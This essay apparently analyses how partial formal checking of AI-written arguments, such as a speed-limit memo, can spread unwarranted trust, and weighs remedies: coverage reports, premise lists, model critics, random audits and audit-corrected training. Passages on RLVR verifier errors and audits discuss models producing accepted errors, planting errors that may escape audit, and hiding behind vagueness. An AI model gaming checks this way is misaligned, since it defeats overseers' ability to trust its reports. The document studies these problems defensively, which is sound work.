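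The participants' beliefs about the labels were less reasonable. In the group that saw only warnings, 38% thought that a headline without one had been checked and verified, although the instructions made clear that it might not have been checked. When true headlines had labels too, a headline without a label had clearly not been checked, but 16% still gave the same answer.

A selective warning can do more harm than good if it reaches too few false claims. The ratings in the first experiment imply that warnings would raise average belief in false headlines if fact-checkers caught fewer than about 21% of them. The threshold for sharing in the second experiment was about 32%. These thresholds are rough because the effect on headlines without a warning probably depends on how many others carry one.

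How far this applies to the memo depends on how the critic reports its results. If the critic reports only "no errors found", readers can't tell which steps it examined, so the memo is like the middle column. If it marks S1, S2 and S6 as proven and leaves the other steps blank, the memo is more like the last column, and belief in S3 might even fall. Readers would still have to understand what a blank means, and about one in six people in the headline experiment didn't.

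However, the headlines were separate claims from many sources, whereas all the steps in a memo have the same writer and lead to one recommendation. A reader who sees a mistake in S2 may trust S3 less, because the mistake suggests a careless writer. That inference is reasonable and would work against the implied truth effect, but we can't tell from the headline experiments which would be stronger.

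### Citations that few readers open

Like citations, a formal proof is supporting evidence that most readers will never inspect. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants the citations were relevant web pages, and for others they were pages the researchers had picked at random from other people's questions.

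Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the other four made no clear difference.

Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that citations increased trust "even when the citations were random", but their tables support this less strongly. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. Making the citations random reduced that gain by 0.27 points, leaving about 0.13. Ding and colleagues don't test this remaining gain separately. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives about 1.3 standard errors, which is generous because their analysis treats ten ratings by the same person as independent. Random citations may have raised trust a little, but this experiment doesn't establish that they did.

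Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. When they looked at a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. This fits the idea that an irrelevant citation raises trust only when nobody looks at it. But the people who looked may have been more suspicious to begin with, so we can't be sure that looking lowered their trust.

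Checking a Lean proof takes much more effort than moving a mouse over a citation, so a council member is even less likely to find out what the proof covers. On the other hand, a citation is at least presented as support for the answer it accompanies. A reader who understood that a proof of S2 does not address S3 would have no reason to treat it as support for S3.

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for literature reviews. The system stops at several points and won't continue until a person has approved its work, yet 22 of the 63 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and it involved no comparison group or formal critic. Still, it suggests that requiring a human to approve the part of an argument that a formal check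 doesn't cover won't guarantee that anyone reads it.

### The VIPER microprocessor

People can also describe a partly proved system to others as if all of it had been proved. In the 1980s a British defence research establishment designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and reactor control, where a fault could kill people. Its designers specified the chip at several levels of detail, from the instructions a programmer uses down to individual logic gates. Machine-assisted proofs showed that some of these levels agreed, but nobody proved that all of them did.

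VIPER nevertheless became known as the first commercial microprocessor with a formal proof of correctness, and people disputed whether it deserved that description and what "proof" should mean. The description overstated a sound mathematical result, as did the headlines about Gödel's argument.

In this case, people described a proof as covering more than it did, in a field where the buyers were engineers and not members of the public. But this is an anecdote. We know how people described the chip, but not how many engineers believed the description or whether any of them tested the unproven parts less thoroughly as a result.

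### Measuring spillover directly

LeanSide provides the most direct evidence about a prover's verdicts, and the headline experiments provide the best evidence about claims that a checker skipped. Neither can replace a test on a mixed argument, because the prover in LeanSide could check almost every step and no claim in the headline experiments depended on any other. The robo-advisor study included a formal verification badge and something important that the proof didn't cover, but it gave people no argument to read. Its result is a reason to doubt that the words "formally verified" impress people very much on their own.

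The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the speed-limit memo to three groups of readers. One group would see no verdict, another would see "passed formal check", and the last would see a verdict that named the three steps the critic had examined. Everyone would then estimate the chance that each of S3, S4 and S5 is true. The difference between the first two groups' estimates would be the trust spillover. If naming the steps reduced it, much of it probably came from readers misunderstanding which steps the check covered.

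To test whether the spillover was excessive, the researchers would also have to control what readers knew about the writer. They could show half of each group a record of earlier memos in which careless writers often failed the check, and the other half a record in which careless writers passed as often as careful ones. Only the first record gives readers a reason to trust the rest of a memo more because it passed. If a pass raised trust equally in both halves, readers would be giving the model credit for a result that training had made uninformative.

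This would take far less work than measuring displacement, because nobody would have to grade thousands of steps. If readers' estimates of S3 typically differ by 25 percentage points, about 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of five points, the rise that the example at the start of this section would justify. For the same chance of detecting an average rise from 50% to 70%, about 25 people in each group would be enough.

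## Ways to review the steps a formal critic cannot reach

Stating which steps a verdict covers is the easiest remedy for partial checking, but it doesn't correct any errors. Other remedies have a person or another model review S3, S4 and S5, or give the writer a reason to leave less of the argument in those steps.

### Coverage reports

A coverage report gives a separate result for each step instead of one verdict on the whole memo:

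| Step | What the critic confirmed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 90 is 25% less than 120 | Both injury counts |
| S2 | A quarter of 800 is 200 | Whether the rest of the city would respond like the pilot streets |
| S3 | Nothing | Whether the lower limit caused the fall |
| S4 | Nothing | What "modest" means, and how long the delay is |
| S5 | Nothing | How much an avoided injury is worth |
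| S6 | The conclusion follows from two premises | Both premises |

This remedy is meant to address trust spillover. There is some reason to expect it to work, since the students who used LeanSide gained confidence after reading what the prover had proved. However, it depends on readers looking at the last column.

OpenAI's recent release of mathematical research shows how much the level of detail matters in reporting formal checks. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, offered Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more, but gave no figure for "many" and no warning about the rest. OpenAI did acknowledge that some unformalized results could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts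 From An Unreleased Model*. The repository puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%, a figure reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. All three came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

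The three withdrawals are only weak evidence that the formalized results are more reliable. They came from a single error, and 58% of the main results had no Lean version, so an error that affected a result at random would have missed the formalized ones 58% of the time. The better reason to trust the formalized results more is that Lean would not accept a proof containing such an error, provided the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

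Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that, as of 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. The work this takes probably varies a lot. The most famous result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mistake. A statement that needed dozens of new definitions would be much harder to check. A coverage report should therefore record separately whether Lean accepted the proof and whether a person has checked the statement.

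An average can also hide a gap in the part a reader cares about. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard went through thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, so the 42% figure would have been a poor guide for him.

A stricter policy is to publish only what the critic has verified, or to publish that first. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. OpenAI had come closer to this with an earlier batch of ten results. It said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped to formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. This policy is reasonable for mathematics, where a formal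 proof of the right statement settles whether a theorem is true. If it were applied to the memo, the council would receive only two sums and an inference.

### Lists of premises

Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and Feng and colleagues' system lists the premises it had to add. For the memo, such a list would cover everything the formal critic cannot check, from the injury counts to the rule about costs and benefits. A person or another model would then review the list.

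Unlike a coverage report, this can remove errors from the remainder, so it reduces the harm from concentration. It should also limit trust spillover, because a council member who reads "assuming that the lower limit caused the fall" is unlikely to think that Lean has proved the causal claim.

A list also helps when an error turns up later. When OpenAI found the sign error, it needed to know which other manuscripts used the faulty construction. One result in the release is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when they wrote. If each had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the other, the proof would have at most an 81% chance of being correct, no matter how carefully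 someone had checked its own 62 pages.

Reviewers can decide which premises deserve the most attention by changing each one by a plausible amount and seeing how far the result moves. If the second injury count should have been 92 instead of 90, the break-even value of an avoided injury rises from about €40,600 to €43,500, or 7%. Allowing for regression to the mean doubled the break-even value, so a reviewer with an hour should spend most of it on S3.

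The main weakness is that a list contains only the premises used in the argument. The city chose the pilot streets after an unusually bad year, but that isn't in the memo, so it won't be on the list. A reviewer who sees "the lower limit caused the fall" has to think to ask how the city chose the streets. It would help to send each causal premise with a question, such as what else changed on those streets that year.

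Having a model review the list is cheaper but less reliable. Feng and colleagues used a model to judge common-sense premises. It approved most of them, and nobody knows how many it should have rejected.

### Language-model critics

A language model can review an ordinary sentence without translating it first. In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) tested how much difference this makes. They collected 1,409 chains of reasoning, with 5,194 steps in total, from four sets of logic problems. Some chains came from language models, and others were correct chains that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by deleting a premise.

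In one study, each step was labeled as valid or invalid, and as *grounded* if every premise came from the problem or an earlier conclusion. Checking only final answers would have missed many errors. On one set of puzzles, Llama 2 got 80% of the answers right, although only 41% of its steps were valid.

Language models detected unsound steps fairly well, while the existing symbolic methods did worse. Ordinary wording is a large part of the problem. A person can see that a game "selected in the Top List" is a game that "is in the Top List", but a solver treats the two phrases as unrelated unless somebody connects them. Sadeddine and Suchanek built a system called VANESSA that uses a neural network to connect simple statements in this way and a deductive program to handle the logic. Its performance came close to that of the language models. A version without the neural network rarely approved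 an invalid step, but it failed to recognize many valid ones.

So language models did better even on deductive steps, where formal methods ought to be strongest. The models in the study are several generations old, and stronger ones are probably better at both judging and translating steps. The result is also weak evidence about causal claims, because every problem contained all the information needed to solve it. A groundedness check would still help with the memo by flagging S3, which appears nowhere in the injury counts. But it would pass S3 if the model's source material included a press release in which the city credited the new limit.

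Reviewing a long argument all at once is hard for models too. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues) arranges an argument as a graph, with an arrow from each statement to every statement that depends on it. A language model then checks each statement only after checking everything it relies on. A statement passes only if all its direct premises have passed and the model accepts the inference from them. The process usually stops at the first failure.

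The user chooses how much text to check at a time. Checking single statements makes an error easier to locate, but someone has to split the text and identify the premises of each piece, which is unreliable in loosely written prose. For such text, Fang and colleagues check a whole paragraph against everything already verified. They report that their method clearly outperformed single-pass review and other ways of splitting arguments, on arithmetic with a clear structure and on free-form explanations.

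Drawing the graph for the memo would be useful in itself because it would show that the forecast in S2 depends on S3, which comes later in the text. However, stopping at the first failure suits a proof better than a memo. If the critic rejected S3, it would never examine the delay or the value of an avoided injury, which the council would also want to know about.

The deeper problem with model critics is that they may miss the same errors as the writer. Suppose one critic catches 40% of the errors in the steps that a formal critic cannot reach. If critics miss errors independently, adding more of them soon catches nearly all the errors. But if half the errors lie in a blind spot that all the models share, and each critic catches 80% of the rest, then one critic still catches 40% of the total, and adding more can never catch more than half.

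| Number of critics | Errors caught if misses are independent | Errors caught with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

Testing a single critic can't show whether several critics would miss errors independently or share a blind spot. If a step starts with a 10% chance of being wrong and the critics never raise false alarms, approval from three of them reduces that chance to about 2% if they miss errors independently and about 5% if they share the blind spot. Sadeddine and Suchanek similarly argue, in general terms, that one black-box model's approval of another adds only marginally to trust.

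New information usually helps with a blind spot. Ten models given only the injury counts may all accept S3, but one model that also has the city's roadworks schedule has a good chance of flagging it.

Critics also raise false alarms. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's headline results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. A person still has to find out whether that reply was right. If a critic that catches 40% of errors also flags 10% of correct steps, it will raise an average of 0.16 justified flags and 0.36 mistaken ones on the four unchecked steps in the ten-step example. About seven in ten of its flags would be mistaken, and a busy reviewer might soon stop reading them.

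### Random audits

A developer whose model writes thousands of memos can't pay people to review every unchecked step, but can pay them to review a sample. Let q be the chance that any given step goes to an auditor, and suppose the unchecked steps contain k errors. Each error escapes selection with probability 1 − q. If the selections are independent, all k escape with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so an auditor who recognizes every error will catch at least one with probability

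1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Audit rate q | 1 error | 3 errors | 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

Auditors miss some errors, so qr replaces q in the formula, where r is the chance that an auditor recognizes an error in a step they check. If r is 0.6 and the audit rate q is 25%, the chance of catching at least one of ten errors falls from 94% to 80%.

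Whether the developer samples individual steps or whole memos also matters. If all ten errors are in the same memo, auditing 10% of memos instead of 10% of steps lowers the chance of catching at least one error from 65% to 10%, because the audit includes either all ten or none.

As the first column of the table shows, random audits do little to protect one council from one bad memo. They are better for measuring how often a model's unchecked steps are wrong. If auditors grade 400 randomly chosen unchecked steps and find that 10% are wrong, the true rate is probably within about three percentage points of that. Repeating the audit during training would show whether the rate is rising, which is the evidence needed to detect displacement.

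This works only if the selection is random. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems in its manuscripts. That supports auditing, but we can't calculate an error rate from three withdrawals without knowing how many manuscripts the auditors examined and how they picked them.

Audits may also discourage deliberate manipulation, provided the selection happens after the memo is finished. Suppose a writer gains one point from a planted error that survives and loses L points for one that an auditor catches. At an audit rate of q, planting an error gains the writer points on average if (1 − q) > qL. For the writer to lose points on average, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain at an audit rate of 10%, and more than three times the gain at 25%.

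### Audits during training

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out what audits can add when a flawed check supplies the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training described earlier. An *accepted error* is a wrong response that passes the check, such as a memo with correct sums and a false S3. Their analysis assumes that the check never rejects a correct response and stays the same throughout training.

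Let h be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The model's responses fall into three groups: correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. Then h rises exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The left-hand term, which Moya and colleagues call *leakage*, can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. The other term is never negative, and it grows with h if the directions stay the same. Accepted errors earn reward too, so the more of them a model already produces, the more strongly training reinforces them.

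In the simplest case, a model chooses between three memos, one of each kind, and has a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so h rises only if it is already above one half. Suppose the model writes the correct memo 30% of the time, the accepted error 20% and the rejected memo 50%. Then h is 40%, so it falls. But training makes both accepted memos more common at the expense of the rejected one, so the council would still receive more memos with a false S3. The correct memo gains about twice as fast as the accepted error. If their percentages were swapped, the accepted error would gain about twice as fast as the correct memo.

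A real language model uses the same parameters to write every memo, so practice at writing confident, well-organized arguments might help false causal claims as much as true ones. Leakage could then be positive, and h could rise from a low starting point.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the verifier's own records cannot reveal the problem. The prompts, responses, verdicts and parameters would be the same whether every accepted response was correct or some were wrong, so no program that has only these records can tell the two situations apart. Such a program also cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without making correct responses rarer, because an adjustment that helped under one assignment of right and wrong would do harm if the labels were swapped.

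This result concerns worst-case guarantees. A developer who already knows, from a source other than the records, what a likely error looks like can still watch for it, as Arunkumar and colleagues did when they counted the features in each explanation.

Audits are another outside source. Moya and colleagues propose *projected audit correction*, which adjusts the ordinary training update using labels that mark some of the accepted responses as correct or incorrect. They prove that an adjustment strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull toward errors makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely at that point in training. They tested the method on simple choice problems and on a language model. With the verifier's reward alone, the language model's reward rose while its correctness fell. The correction reversed that trend, even though auditors had labeled only some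 of the responses.

This is the most direct remedy for displacement, but it depends heavily on the labels. If the auditor has no traffic data, the correction may only train the model to make S3 sound plausible. S5 is even harder to label, because two competent auditors could disagree about the value of an avoided injury without either making a mistake. They could reasonably label the narrower question of whether the memo gave any support for S5.

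### Penalties for avoidable vagueness

A writer who expects to be checked has a reason to be vague. Suppose a failed step loses one point and an unchecked sentence loses none. If a model assigns a 20% chance to its estimate of the total delay being wrong, stating the figure loses 0.2 points on average, while writing that the delay is "modest" loses none. Deducting 0.3 points for vagueness would make stating the figure the better choice.

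S4 is a good target for such a penalty if the model's source material contained the 40-second delay and the 200,000 daily trips. The council would then see the total delay and could decide for itself whether it was modest.

The same penalty would do harm if applied to S5. The model could value an injury at €100,000 and report that the benefit is 2.5 times the cost. At €20,000 an injury, the benefit would be only half the cost. A formal critic will pass either calculation, so the model could invent a value without risking a failed check. The memo's coverage would rise, but the council would receive a precise ratio instead of "The benefit outweighs the delay", which readers would recognise as a judgement and might question.

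Causal claims have the same problem. A model that has to give a probability for S3 can write that the lower limit is 90% likely to have caused the fall. The small program described earlier produced the same figure when it left out the roadworks.

The penalty should therefore apply only where the source material contains the missing figure, and every number in the memo should cite its source. For S5, the model could give the break-even value instead of choosing its own. The scorer also has to detect omissions, or the model can avoid the penalty by deleting S4.

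This remedy has the least evidence. No published experiment seems to have tested it on arguments, and the training experiments with checkable constraints suggest caution because rewarding precise features of an answer often made the rest of it worse. Fang and colleagues also warn that breaking loosely structured text into the smallest possible steps makes checking brittle. Part of LogicTrack's score gives no credit to a sentence the system can't translate, which already applies a crude version of this penalty to every vague sentence, whether or not anyone could have made it precise.

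### The remedies applied to the speed-limit memo

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage report | The lack of any check on S3, S4, S5 or the forecast in S2 | Whether any of them is false |
| List of premises | The rule behind S6, and the assumption that the pilot streets resemble the city | The bad year before the trial |
| Language-model critic | The switch from delay per trip to total delay | Roadworks that its material doesn't mention |
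| Random audit of 25% of steps | Any given error, one time in four | The same error, three times in four |
| Penalty for vagueness | "Modest", where the source had figures | A false S3, and the value judgement in S5 |

For a single memo, the council can skip the sampling, because only three steps went unchecked and one person can review them all. A sensible reviewer would start with the list of premises and ask the transport department how it chose the pilot streets and what else changed there that year. The answers would probably reveal both the bad year and any roadworks. A model with the same records could then rework the estimate for S3, and a formal critic could check the new sums. The council would still have to decide what an avoided injury is worth.
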